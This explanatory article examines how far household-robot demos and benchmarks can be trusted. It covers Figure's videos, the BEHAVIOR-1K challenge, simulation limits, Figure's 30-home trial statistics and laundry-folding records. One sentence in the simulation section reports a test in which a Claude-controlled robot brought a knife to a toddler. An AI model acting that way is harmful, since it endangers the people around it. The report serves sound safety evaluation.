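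Rivière and Denain argue that a home robot working while its owner is out could take five times as long as a person without losing its value. Slowness matters more when someone is waiting for a glass of water, or when a person has to step in several times during an hour of slow work.

### Familiar rooms and helpful objects

Figure released a second household video a little over a month after the kitchen run. In Figure's *Helix Tidies the Living Room*, the robot sprays and wipes a table, sweeps toy blocks into a bin, throws a pillow onto the couch and turns off the television with a remote control. It slings its towel over its shoulder when it needs both hands. A third video, in Figure's *Helix 02 Makes the Bed*, shows two robots tidying a bedroom in under two minutes. They hang up clothes, close a book and spread a comforter together. According to Figure, the robots exchange no messages,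 and each predicts the other's actions from its movements.

The videos show an impressive variety of movements, but Figure doesn't say how many attempts either one took. It says Helix learned the new skills "just by adding new data", but not whether any of that data came from the rooms in the videos. If it did, the robot may have learned where this particular couch stands, and a viewer would be wrong to expect the same performance at home. Futurism similarly questioned how the kitchen robot would manage in a different and perhaps messier kitchen.

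Figure also describes the bedroom run as thousands of consecutive correct decisions. The policy does update its movements many times a second, but this description makes success sound less likely than it is. Most small errors in hand position do no harm, because the next update corrects them. The calculation for the 61 actions applies to steps where a mistake, such as dropping a plate, can ruin the chore, and two minutes of tidying contain far fewer of those steps than updates.

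The choice of objects can also make a task easier. Rivière and Denain describe a robot at Berkeley that helps assemble a simple IKEA shelf. It works with only one type of plank, the last plank has custom-made handles, and a person drives all the screws. In the earbud video, magnets in the case probably help pull the earbuds into place. When a robot from Physical Intelligence unlocks a door, it turns the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had trained on that lock.

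These practices aren't cheating if the company discloses them, but they do limit what a viewer can conclude. *It Can Think* suggests crediting a robot with exactly what the footage shows and no other ability. A robot that loads one dishwasher may be unable to load another model, and one that folds T-shirts may fail with a sweatshirt. This rule is too strict as a prediction, since some policies do work in unfamiliar places, but it is a sensible starting point for a clip with no other information.

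Generalisation is difficult to show in a video because, as Levine explains, it is "a property of many trials, not of one trial". A robot that puts an unfamiliar mug on an unfamiliar shelf may have done something harder than a backflip it has practised millions of times, but the backflip looks far more impressive on film. A company that wants attention therefore has a reason to film the less informative demonstration. Levine's own company also competes for attention with demonstration videos, and he includes them when he says the technology is still at an early stage.

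### A human shape

A robot that can carry a stack of bowls across a kitchen may be unable to carry a glass, open an unfamiliar cupboard or stop when a child runs past. These abilities may depend on separate training data, and a policy can have one without the others. A person who can carry the bowls can almost certainly do the rest, so viewers have good reasons to generalise from what they see a person do, but those reasons may not apply to a robot.

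Viewers are more likely to make this mistake because the robot's head, two arms and human way of walking invite comparison with a person. Few would make it about an industrial arm bolted to the kitchen floor, even if it loaded the dishwasher equally well. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids for warehouses, told MIT Technology Review that it is easy to make a robot look like a person and far harder to make it move like one, as *Media Monitor* reported in October 2026. Even human-looking movement is little evidence of good judgement. Figure trained the balance layer of Helix 02 to copy recorded human motion, so the robot may walk naturally even when it is heading for the wrong cupboard.

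Speech probably strengthens the effect. At Tesla's event, a guest who had had a good conversation with an Optimus could reasonably assume it would understand a request to clear the glasses. The operator would have understood, but the robot's own software might not have. Charlie Kemp of Hello Robot, which sells robots to people with limited mobility, told reporters at the Boston conference that nobody really knows whether a robot can do something until it tries.

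### Longer footage

Figure has also published an uncut hour of package sorting, which is better evidence than its household clips. It shows a humanoid picking parcels off a conveyor belt, turning them so a scanner can read the barcodes, and moving them to another belt. The robot handles cardboard boxes quickly and roughly, but it is gentler with plastic packages, which it smooths out first. Figure claimed 95% accuracy. Rivière and Denain put the reliability above 95% and noted that the robot sometimes struggled but recovered without long failures. It was about four times slower than an average worker.

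Choosing the best footage helps much less when the video lasts an hour, because it contains so many attempts. Suppose the robot handles one parcel every five seconds (an invented pace), or 720 an hour, and gets 95% of them right. If the company filmed 20 such hours and published the best one, luck would typically raise the score by only about 1.5 percentage points, provided the errors were independent. With the four-minute kitchen chore, publishing the best of 20 takes could make a robot that nearly always fails look as if it never does.

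Figure has also shown a robot sorting packages in a live stream. Levine told The Peterman Post that he thought the stream demonstrated generalisation, and he praised live demonstrations and long time-lapse recordings as ways to show it. Rivière and Denain, who assessed a different demonstration, the uncut hour, saw no demonstration that the robot could handle other types or sizes of package. The two judgements are compatible, because the robot has to adjust hundreds of times an hour to parcels that land in slightly different positions, while the belt, the lighting and the job stay the same. In a household, a robot would have to adapt to changes in its surroundings and tasks as well as to small differences in position.

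Long footage can also leave out part of what people did. Physical Intelligence ran a robot at an espresso machine for 13 hours. Levine says it spilled coffee grounds a few times and wiped them up with a cloth. However, a person updated its instructions about every five minutes, or roughly 150 times over the whole run, and told it when to clean the machine. Although the arm moved autonomously for 13 hours, it would be misleading to describe the whole system that way, because a person did much of the planner's work.

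Companies find it harder to discard failures when they demonstrate a robot to a live audience. According to It Can Think, Dyna Robotics founder Jason Ma gave a conference talk while one of the company's robots folded T-shirts on the same stage, in surroundings that were new to it. He could not redo the demonstration if it failed, so the company must have been confident that the robot would keep working. The demonstration did not show how the robot would handle other clothes, such as trousers.

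A short video can prove that something is possible, because one real success is enough. If the kitchen run was autonomous, it showed that a single learned system can make a robot walk with dishes in its hands, stack them and close a drawer with its hip, which had been open to doubt. That holds however many takes the run needed. Levine says that a demonstration can be a very good indicator of progress if the company presents it forthrightly, though it doesn't show how close the robot is to being reliable enough for practical use.

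### Questions for a viewer

1. Who controlled the robot, and which parts of it? "Uses AI" could describe a machine that walks by itself while an operator moves its hands. A clear statement covers the whole body for the whole video.
2. Who decided on the steps? One request at the start is a harder test than a new instruction every few minutes.
3. How many attempts did the company make, and what happened in the others? "The third of five takes" would tell a viewer more than another minute of footage.
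4. Is it one continuous shot at normal speed? Running water and people walking in the background look wrong when the video is speeded up, but an empty room gives no such clue.
5. Had the robot trained in this room, or with these objects? "A new home" may still mean the same towels and toys as in training.
6. Who chose the task, and how long did the company have to prepare? An outsider's request on the spot is better than a challenge answered five days later, which in turn is better than a task the company chose itself.
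7. What did people do before the first frame and after the last? Someone may have turned every cup to face the robot, and the missing spatula may be in the oven.

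## Household tasks in simulation

Demonstration videos leave out the failed takes, but researchers working in simulation can count every attempt and start each one from the same position. Simulated accidents also harm no one. In a simulation run by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, a robot controlled by Claude brought a knife to a toddler.

Simulated trials are also cheap. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,000 attempts cost about $300 and took about 20 hours on eight machines. Each simulated home ran at less than a fifth of real speed, so the team saved time only by running many homes at once. They also saved the state of the robot and the room once per simulated second, so after a failure they could go back to the moment before it and try something else.

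### A chore written as conditions

The LIBERO tests described earlier use short tasks for a single arm. The best-known benchmark for whole chores is *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 1,000 activities from a group led by Stanford University. The researchers collected about 2,000 activities from WikiHow and from surveys of how people spend their time, then asked 1,461 people which ones they would like a robot to do. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor scored highest, and playing games scored lowest. The researchers kept the 909 most wanted activities and added 91 from an earlier benchmark, *BEHAVIOR* (2021).

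Each activity has a goal, which people without technical training wrote as a list of conditions on objects. A condition may say that one thing is inside another, or that a piece of food is cooked. Suppose three empty cans are lying around a house (the number is only an example). In plain notation, the goal of picking up the rubbish would be

inside(can 1, bin) and inside(can 2, bin) and inside(can 3, bin)

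The robot has to find a can, drive to it, grasp it, take it to the bin and let go, then repeat this for the other cans. It also has to keep track of where it has already looked, because the bin looks much the same after one can as after two. A similar task that Li and colleagues tested took at least 16 steps, such as "navigate", "pick" and "place".

If time runs out with two cans in the bin, the robot gets partial credit, called the Q-score:

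Q = conditions met ÷ conditions in the goal = 2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.67

A partly completed task still counts as a failure in the success rate. When a goal can be met in more than one way, the score is based on the version the robot came closest to completing. Knocking over a lamp on the way doesn't lower the score unless the lamp is part of the goal.

Li and colleagues published the activities for researchers to use, and an annual contest now uses some of them. The contest robot is a simulated Galaxea R1 Pro with a wheeled base, a torso that bends, two arms with simple grippers, and cameras on its head and wrists.

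### Two years of the challenge

The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025) set 50 household activities and supplied 200 recordings of people teleoperating the simulated robot for each one, 10,000 in all. Robots had twice as long as the human operators had needed on average. Five of the 18 teams that entered never completed a task, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025). *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the winning policy, which was built on π0.5. It completed 12.4% of its attempts on hidden test scenes and had a Q-score of 0.26. The runner-up, described in *Openpi Comet* (2025), completed 11.4%.

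These policies were tested in familiar homes, where only the robot's starting position and the positions of the objects it needed changed between attempts. The winning policy's developers had replaced the words of its instructions with a learned code for each of the 50 tasks, so its score is no evidence of whether a robot can follow a spoken request.

Larchenko and colleagues later sorted the failures in ten of the tasks by cause. Poor dexterity caused the most, about 30, most often because the robot could not pick up or place an object accurately. Doing things in the wrong order caused 13, and falling over caused about seven, since the robot can tip over even though it has wheels. Many of the ordering mistakes arose because the human operators had often kept moving after they reached the goal, and a policy trained on those extra movements tended to stop too early. The team cut the extra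 movements from the recordings for its 2026 policy, and ordering mistakes fell by about half. Dexterity failures did not decline, perhaps because more attempts reached the difficult grasps.

For the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026), the organisers doubled the number of tasks to 100 and cut the time limit to one and a half times the human average. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* that the best success rate still rose to 48.2%, with a Q-score of 0.683, and that their own entry came second with 41.2%. The new tasks do not explain the improvement, because on the 50 tasks from 2025, their system succeeded in 38.1% of attempts on the public test scenes, compared with 11.2% for the 2025 winner.

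Results varied enormously between chores, which the average does not show. He and colleagues ran their system 30 times on each task, with these results for seven of them.

| Task | Complete successes | Average Q-score |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up trash | 30 of 30 | 1.00 |
| Putting dishes away after cleaning | 26 of 30 | 0.94 |
| Scrubbing the bathroom floor | 19 of 30 | 0.63 |
| Setting the table | 7 of 30 | 0.67 |
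| Sorting vegetables | 1 of 30 | 0.71 |
| Picking up toys | 0 of 30 | 0.45 |
| Cleaning a trumpet | 0 of 30 | 0.00 |

The system got a higher Q-score for sorting vegetables than for scrubbing the floor, though it finished the vegetables only once. An owner might be happy with a table that lacks one fork, but probably not with a freezer left open after the robot has put nearly everything away. Q-scores don't reflect this difference. *RoboHarness* (2026) lists the 2025 winner at 0.67 for picking up trash, and systems have clearly improved since then. More than one system can also scrub the bathroom floor, which is what people most wanted a robot to scrub. The entry in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) completed that task in seven of ten attempts.

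A policy that has learned a chore can still fail after small changes to the scene. Larchenko and colleagues' Q-score for cooking bacon fell from 0.757 in 2025 to zero in 2026. In seven of the ten new test scenes, the tray was on a lower shelf of the fridge, about 41 centimetres below its position in every training recording. The lower position is probably only part of the reason, since the policy also scored zero in the other three scenes.

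He et al. also measured the effect of choosing the best takes. Their system succeeded in 40.9% of attempts on the public scenes. When they took the best result for each scene from all their earlier runs, which used various settings, the figure was 79.5%. The contest forbids this and accepts only one attempt per scene, from a single run of the final policy (BEHAVIOR Challenge, 2026).

### The claim that humanoids fail 88% of household tasks

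Ticong (April 2026) wrote in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* that humanoid robots "still fail roughly 88% of household tasks", citing Stanford HAI's yearly survey of AI, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The claim is based on the Index's figure of 12.4%, the winning team's success rate in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge. That passage does not mention humanoids, which the Index covers separately.

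The headline presented one policy's result on a simulated wheeled robot as a failure rate for humanoids in general. The test used no physical robot, and the policy attempted 50 tasks, not the 1,000 that the article mentions. The 88% rate was also the best of 18 entries, so it doesn't describe a typical robot of any kind. Replacing it with 52%, the 2026 winner's failure rate, would update the number without correcting the mistake.

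The 12.4% and an 89.4% success rate on another benchmark, RLBench, both come from simulations, although Ticong presents the difference as a gap between the laboratory and the home. The Index's RLBench figure covers 18 short tasks, such as picking up or stacking objects, with 100 demonstrations of each. The robot is a stationary arm. In BEHAVIOR, the robot drives between rooms and handles several objects, and the human operators needed more than six minutes per task on average.

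Length alone could account for much of the difference. On the same assumptions as in the 61-action kitchen example, a robot with an 89.4% chance of success at each step would finish a 16-step chore

0.894¹⁶ ≈ 17%

of the time. With 19 steps, the figure would be 12%. This doesn't prove that the steps in the two benchmarks are equally hard, but it shows that a robot could do very well on one and badly on the other without being worse at any single movement. Recovery was indeed rare in 2025. The training recordings contain almost no examples of it, and Larchenko and colleagues say that a single failed grasp ended many attempts.

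*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested how well general language models could control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with legs and three-fingered hands. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks. Those tasks included playing a toy piano and making a chess move, so the 61%, like the 12.4%, is not a success rate for housework. The models did much worse on the chores. Together they put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

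### From the simulated apartment to a real one

Li and colleagues tested how well a policy's performance in simulation carried over to a real robot. They scanned a mock apartment, built a copy of it in the simulator and trained the policy there to collect rubbish by choosing among ready-made skills, such as picking up an object. The policy succeeded in about 40% of 50 simulated attempts but in none of 26 attempts with a real two-armed robot in the mock apartment. When a person chose the skills instead, the real robot succeeded in about 22% of 27 attempts.

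In the second real test, the person presumably chose skills well, so the 78% failure rate must be due mostly to the robot's movements or its difficulty in locating objects. Grasping caused around 40% of the failures in both real tests. It caused none in the simulator, where an object stuck to the gripper as soon as all the fingers touched it. The trained policy also chose the wrong skill because the real camera images differed from the simulated ones, for example in the grain of a wooden table. These errors made up 44% of its failures.

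In a separate simulated test, the researchers switched off the automatic grip, and success rates on all three of their tasks, which had ranged from 42% to 77%, fell to zero. A simulated success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the simulator handles grasping.

Recent results depend on other simplifications that simulation allows. Larchenko and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra control the robot in 14 tasks that their own policy did badly, and the average Q-score rose from 0.108 to 0.639. The simulation paused while the model worked out each step, whereas food in a real pan would keep cooking, and a typical attempt took about 17 times as long as it would have in real time. The model also received the positions of objects from simulated depth images, accurate to within about a thousandth of a millimetre, which no household robot's camera can match. In some of He and colleagues'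 tests, the robot finished chores in 211 seconds on average, compared with 313 seconds for human operators. But the software that sped up its movements did not explicitly limit acceleration or motor force, so a real robot might be unable to follow them.

Simulation can still be useful if it puts policies in the right order. To check this, researchers run several policies both in simulation and on real robots, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of success rates:

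r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here *x* is a policy's simulated success rate, *y* is its real one, and the bars mark the averages. A value of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear trend. Li and colleagues' comparison involved only one trained policy, so it can't be used to calculate a correlation.

A simulator whose results correlate highly with real ones can still misrank similar policies and overstate how often they succeed. In an invented example, five policies succeed in 0%, 40%, 45%, 50% and 100% of simulated attempts, and in 0%, 50%, 45%, 40% and 100% of real ones. The correlation is 0.98, almost entirely because of the policies at 0% and 100%, but the simulator ranks the middle three in reverse order. This would mislead a developer choosing between similar versions of a policy. The correlation also stays the same if every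 real success rate is halved, so a simulator with a perfect correlation could show 80% success for a robot that succeeds 40% of the time in the owner's home.

### Cloth, water and soft fingers

Simulators are most reliable with rigid objects that move freely. A simulated towel is typically a mesh of linked points, so it cannot show folds smaller than the spacing between those points. Simulators often treat water as particles, but a few thousand particles do not run down the side of a jug the way real water does. Soft fingertips flatten against a cup and grip it over an area that changes with pressure. A simulator that treats the fingers as hard approximates this area with a few points of contact, so it may let the cup slip when a real hand would hold it, or hold the cup when a real hand would let it slip.

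OmniGibson, the simulator behind BEHAVIOR-1K, models cloth and liquids, and Li and colleagues say that more than half of the 1,000 activities would be impossible without such features. It replaces some other processes with rules. Food warms up when it is near a switched-on heat source, and dough in a hot enough oven turns into a pie. Success at a simulated baking task therefore doesn't show whether the robot would have burned the crust.

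The 2026 contest included washing a baseball cap and scrubbing a floor, but none of its 100 tasks was folding laundry or making a bed, two of the chores Figure has chosen for its household robots. The simulation also has no people, because Li and colleagues left out activities that involve them, so nobody walks through the kitchen, takes back a plate or changes their mind.

### Testing a policy inside generated video

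Developers can train a network on video of real towels instead of writing down the physics of a towel. The network takes the current camera images and the robot's next movements, and generates the images that the cameras should record a moment later. The policy being tested responds to those images with its next movements, without touching any real or simulated object, and the cycle repeats until a person or another model judges whether the chore is done.

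The same kind of network can also control a robot. He and colleagues built their contest entry on Cosmos 3, an Nvidia model that generates future images and movements together. They call this a world action model and report that it did much better than their early attempts with π0.5. This suggests that learning to predict video helps a policy act, but it doesn't show that the predictions are accurate enough to test a policy.

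Video used for testing must be accurate, particularly about failures. If most of the training recordings show successful grasps, the network may generate a cup rising in the gripper when the real one would have slipped, much as the image generator in π0.7 can draw a grasp that the robot cannot perform. Errors also build up, because each generated image becomes the starting point for the next. A cup that vanishes behind the robot's arm may reappear in a different colour, and a six-minute chore gives many chances for this to happen. Video can look good and still contain such mistakes. WorldArena, a benchmark cited by He and colleagues, rates these models on how useful they are for evaluating policies as well as on image quality.

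Developers can check a video model as they would an ordinary simulator, by running the same policies on real robots and comparing the results. The comparison has to include policies that fail in different ways. A model that shows every grasp succeeding would closely match the real results for a policy that rarely drops objects, but it would be useless for identifying a policy that often drops them.

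## Counted trials on real robots, including in unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure published a count of its robots' failures, which is unusual for a maker of home humanoids. The company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in its Figure 03 robots to put toys in a basket, fold towels and make beds. With the Helix 2.5 model, the robots completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%.

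### Thirty rented homes

Figure had collected no data in these homes. The robots used each home's own sofa, bed and folding surface, while Figure supplied the toys, towels and bedding. According to *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, an AI model checked that none of these objects had appeared in the training for the three chores, and people then reviewed its findings. Before each attempt, staff scattered the toys over the floor and furniture, dropped the towels without straightening them, or messed up the bed.

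An attempt succeeded only if the robot finished the whole chore within a time limit and nobody had to step in for safety. If the robot folded a towel but didn't get it into the basket, the attempt failed.

| Chore | Condition for success | Time limit | Helix 2.5 | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 1 minute per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
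| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 3 minutes per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Making the bed | Two pillows and both upper corners of the duvet in place, duvet flat | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Total | | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

The control policies differed only in that they were not pretrained on recordings of people. Figure's text gives their total as 9%, although 35 out of 420 is 8.3%. IT之家's *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026) reported it as 8%.

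In the result Figure calls "zero-shot", only the homes and the objects were new to the robot. For each chore, Figure had trained a separate version of the network in other places. It kept each version fixed throughout the test and did not use results from the 30 homes to choose which version to test.

Figure also ran and scored the test itself. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes the comparison with the control as blind. If the staff in the homes did not know which policy was running, bias could not have led them to stop the control sooner. Blinding does not affect how the homes were chosen, and the reporter for 极客公园 thought they still looked like 30 well-lit show homes. Success also depended only on the toys, so the scores don't show whether the robot would have left a phone or a half-finished jigsaw where it was.

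Adcock posted four hours of footage from the homes, far more than companies usually release, but outsiders can't use it to check the count of 237 successes in Helix 2.5's 420 attempts. If an attempt took five minutes on average (a figure assumed for illustration), all 420 would have lasted 35 hours, and the footage would cover about a ninth of that time.

### The easiest objects and the hardest chore

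Tidying toys had the lowest success rate, even though a toy is easier to handle than a duvet. The likely reason is the number of toys. If a chore has *n* parts and each succeeds independently with the same probability *r*, the robot completes the whole chore with probability *p* = *r*ⁿ, so

r = p^(1/n)

With 14 toys and a success rate of 40%, *r* is 0.40^(1/14), or about 94%. The same calculation gives these rates for the other chores, counting four towels and four parts of the bed.

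| Chore | Parts | Helix 2.5, per part | Control, per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | 14 | 94% | 81% |
| Folding towels | 4 | 89% | 54% |
| Making the bed | 4 | 91% | 58% |

These estimates are rough, because a robot that is short of time or stuck behind a sofa will fail at several toys in a row. But they help explain Figure's headline result. They suggest that the control, which scored 5% on toys, got about four toys out of five into the basket. Pretraining raised the estimated rate per toy from 81% to 94%, which became an eightfold improvement under strict scoring.

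Strict scoring is still a sensible choice for a home robot. One toy left on the carpet matters little, but partial credit would also give a good score to a robot that folds three towels and leaves the fourth hanging off the table every time. The most useful report would give both the strict and partial-credit scores.

### How precise the 56% is

If Figure repeated the whole trial with the same robots in similar homes, it would not get exactly 237 successes again. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If many testers ran such trials and each calculated an interval in this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the robot's true success rate. For *n* independent attempts with a success rate of *p*, the usual approximation is

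interval = p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

For Helix 2.5 this gives

0.564 ± 1.96 × √(0.564 × 0.436 ÷ 420) = 0.564 ± 0.047

or roughly 52% to 61%. Each chore had only 140 attempts, so the separate intervals are wider: 32% to 48% for toys, 54% to 70% for towels and 59% to 75% for beds. The robot was clearly worse at the toys, but the five-point difference between towels and beds could easily be chance. Chance can't explain the gap of 48 points between Helix 2.5 and the control, which has an interval of about 43 to 54 points.

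The formula treats the attempts as independent, and attempts in the same home are not. A very soft mattress or a narrow gap beside the bed affects every attempt to make that bed. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the width of the interval by

√[1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where *m* is the number of attempts per home, here 14 on average, and *ρ* (rho) measures how alike the attempts within a home are. A value of 0 means that the home makes no difference, and a value of 1 means that every attempt in a home has the same outcome. Figure has not released results for each home, so *ρ* is unknown. If it were 0.2, the interval would be nearly twice as wide, from 47% to 65%. If it were 1, Figure would in effect have had 30 attempts instead of 420, and the interval would run from about 39% to 74%.

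According to 极客公园, the robot succeeded at least once in each of the 30 homes. Its success rate in some homes could still have been low, because a robot that succeeds only a quarter of the time has a 98% chance of at least one success in 14 attempts.

These intervals do not account for differences between the rented homes and other people's homes. Figure did not choose the homes at random from all homes in America, and no formula can correct for stairs, steep loft ceilings or a dog if the sample included none.

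### What the rates would mean for an owner

Suppose a household gives its robot five chores a day. The expected number of failures per day is 5 × (1 − p).

| Success rate | Failures | Days without any failure |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | About two a day | 6% |
| 95% | One every four days | 77% |
| 99% | One every 20 days | 95% |

At a 56% success rate, the owner would have to check every chore and might well find it quicker to do the work themselves. Rivière and Denain suggest that a robot that did laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability would open up a large market, even at around $20,000. At 90%, a robot doing five chores a day would still fail once every two days on average. That may be acceptable if it folds towels badly, but not if it breaks plates.

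Demonstrating a high success rate also takes many attempts. A robot with a true success rate of 99% has a probability of 0.99ⁿ of completing *n* attempts without a failure, which drops below 5% at 299 attempts. Showing a success rate of at least 99% with the usual 95% confidence therefore takes about 300 attempts in a row without a failure. With one failure, it takes about 470 attempts in total, and with two, about 630. Figure's 420 attempts could have demonstrated 99% only if every one had succeeded. Showing 99.9% takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

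### Folding at 99%

Several companies report much higher success rates for folding alone. Rivière and Denain collected the results published up to February 2026. Physical Intelligence reported 95% for T-shirts and shorts and 75% for harder items such as jeans, which took its robots at least ten times as long as they take a person.

Dyna Robotics had the longest record. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with a 99.4% success rate and no interventions. That is about one napkin every 100 seconds. The company calls this 60% of human speed, which would mean a person takes about a minute per napkin. At a commercial laundry, Dyna's robot then folded over 200,000 towels for ten business clients in three months, and 99% of them met the quality standard. A French company, Gobano Robotics, now reports 99.5% in an industrial laundry and 18 hours of folding towels without human help,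 according to Nikitas (2026), in *Γαλλικό ρομπότ διπλώνει πετσέτες 18 ώρες χωρίς ανθρώπινη βοήθεια*.

The Dyna figures are the best evidence so far that a learned policy can keep working for months, but they come from a site with one kind of task and near-identical towels. A laundry can also tolerate a 1% failure rate, or about 2,000 rejects in 200,000 towels, because an employee can refold them. In a home, the owner would have to do that.

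Sunday Robotics, a Californian start-up, claims that its wheeled robot Memo can fold laundry reliably in unfamiliar homes. 极客公园 reported that Memo, using the company's ACT-2 model, folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) without help. The test included clothes that Memo had not specifically trained on, according to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026).

极客公园 warns against comparing this with Figure's 62% for towels, because Sunday counted each garment as a separate attempt and Figure required four towels in a row. If attempts are independent, a robot that succeeds with 99.1% of garments would fold four in a row roughly 96% of the time, so the scoring accounts for only a small part of the gap. Some of the rest may come from differences between the robots, since Memo does not have to balance on two legs while it handles the cloth. Seven failures in 785 attempts give a confidence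 interval of about 98.2% to 99.6% for the success rate, so Sunday's claim of more than 99% is plausible but not quite established.

Sunday published a second set of numbers on 4 December 2026, which 周 (2026) describes in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*. Over several weeks, Memo did 121 folding jobs in 20 homes and handled 1,860 garments. It needed no teleoperation for 99.8% of the working time, and human takeovers lasted less than three minutes on average.

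The 99.8% is a share of time, so it doesn't show how many jobs Memo finished without help. If each job of about 15 garments took an hour (an invented figure), the 121 jobs would total 7,260 minutes, and people would have intervened for 0.2% of that, or 14.5 minutes. That could be about five interventions of nearly three minutes each, affecting roughly 4% of the jobs, or 29 interventions of 30 seconds each, affecting as many as 24%. The 99.8% also doesn't account for any garment that Memo folded badly while nobody stepped in.

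### Is the trouble the unfamiliar home?

极客公园 reported two criticisms of Figure's results from people in the industry. Tony Zhao, Sunday's chief executive, replied that useful work needs both generalisation and reliability, and that the robot had failed nearly half the time. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing his own humanoid systems, praised Figure for publishing the numbers but argued that they prove its method, learning by imitation, does not generalise. By his definition, a robot generalises only if it works in a new place every time.

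Both men compete with Figure, and Zhao's point is hard to dispute. But Ensslen's definition doesn't separate difficulty with unfamiliar homes from difficulty with the task itself, and the two need different remedies. If a robot succeeds 56% of the time in new homes but 95% of the time in a home it has trained in, the unfamiliar setting is the problem, and recordings from more homes should help. If it also succeeds 56% of the time in the home it trained in, it generalises well but is bad at making beds.

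To tell these apart, a tester has to compare the same chore in familiar and unfamiliar homes. Physical Intelligence did this for π0.5, its wheeled two-armed system from 2025. It took the robot to homes that had supplied no training data and gave it broad instructions such as putting the dishes in the sink, wiping up a spill or closing the cabinets. It also trained a comparison policy on data from the test locations. Rivière and Denain report that π0.5, trained on recordings from about 104 homes, came close to this policy, although π0.5 often failed on the first try. For those chores, then, an unfamiliar home was no longer the main obstacle.

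Physical Intelligence scored that test mainly by progress, so a robot that moved half the dishes to the sink got about half the credit. Its percentages therefore can't be compared with Figure's.

The successor model, π0.6, folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Even if every fold had succeeded, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 6%.

Helix 2.5 also did about as well as Helix 02, which had trained in the place where Figure tested it. This is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because the two models also differed in other ways. Figure could have settled the argument with Ensslen in a week by training Helix 2.5 in a few homes and then testing it there.

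### Comparing policies fairly

The Toyota Research Institute put more effort than most groups into comparing policies. Its researchers took a model pretrained on many tasks, fine-tuned it for particular tasks, and compared it with specialist policies, each trained from scratch on a single task. According to Rivière and Denain, the comparison included 1,800 attempts on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. The pretrained model matched or beat the specialists on nearly all tasks.

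The researchers ran the policies in random order, and the people operating the robots did not know which one was in use. Random order matters because test conditions change over time. If a team tests the old policy on Monday and the new one on Thursday, the new one may benefit from better light, a repaired gripper or a tester who has learned where to put the cup.

The closer two policies are in success rate, the more attempts it takes to tell them apart. A few dozen attempts are enough to detect a gap like Figure's, 56% against 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 56% and 61%, a tester needs about 1,500 attempts with each policy. That is 3,000 attempts for one comparison on one task, well over the 1,800 real-robot attempts in Toyota's whole study. If a developer runs two versions with similar success rates 20 times each and keeps the one that does better, the choice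 depends mostly on luck.

Toyota's model was trained mainly on recordings of robots, while Figure's was trained on recordings of people. Together, the two studies make it fairly safe to conclude that broad pretraining helps, but neither shows how much of each kind of recording a home robot needs.

Toyota and Figure both tested their own work. RoboArena, a project that university researchers started in 2025, spreads the testing over several laboratories. Each laboratory has the same type of robot arm but chooses its own tasks and objects, so it is hard for developers to prepare for them in advance. A tester runs two policies on the same task without knowing which is which, then records which did better. RoboArena combines the results into a ranking, which can include policies that were never tested against each other.

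A buyer can't tell from a ranking how often a robot fails, though. If one policy succeeds in 30% of attempts and another in 10%, the better one wins about 79% of the comparisons in which exactly one of them succeeds. If the success rates are 97% and 90%, it wins about 78%. The rankings would look almost identical, even though the first pair would be useless in a home and the second nearly good enough. RoboArena also tests arms on tables, so its results don't cover walking around furniture.

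Zhao has complained that every company uses different robots, objects and rooms, and that outsiders rarely learn how many attempts a demonstration took. In July 2026 Sunday proposed a reporting standard called Solve, under which a company would state which tasks its robot can do, under what conditions, and how much extra training or human help it needs in a new place. Sunday wrote the standard, ran the test and then announced that Memo had met it for folding clothes, so the proposal still lacks an independent evaluator.

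### Chore by chore

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated robots for Epoch AI on six household chores, using the best robot for each chore, whether or not it was humanoid. Their scale has five levels: early research stage, significant limits in lab, validated in lab, pilot deployment and production deployment.

| Chore | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Reliable with simple items, but no commercial use with the full range of clothes |
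| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | π0.5 did every part in new homes, often not at the first try |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Several robots did parts of the job, none did all of it |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot had taken the bag out of its bin and closed it |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | A Unitree robot poured water on leaves and on the floor |
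| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | No general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad |

None of the six had reached pilot deployment, which the two analysts define as real use on a limited scale. Memo's weeks in 20 homes arguably meet that definition for laundry, although Sunday chose the homes from its own waiting list and counted the results itself.

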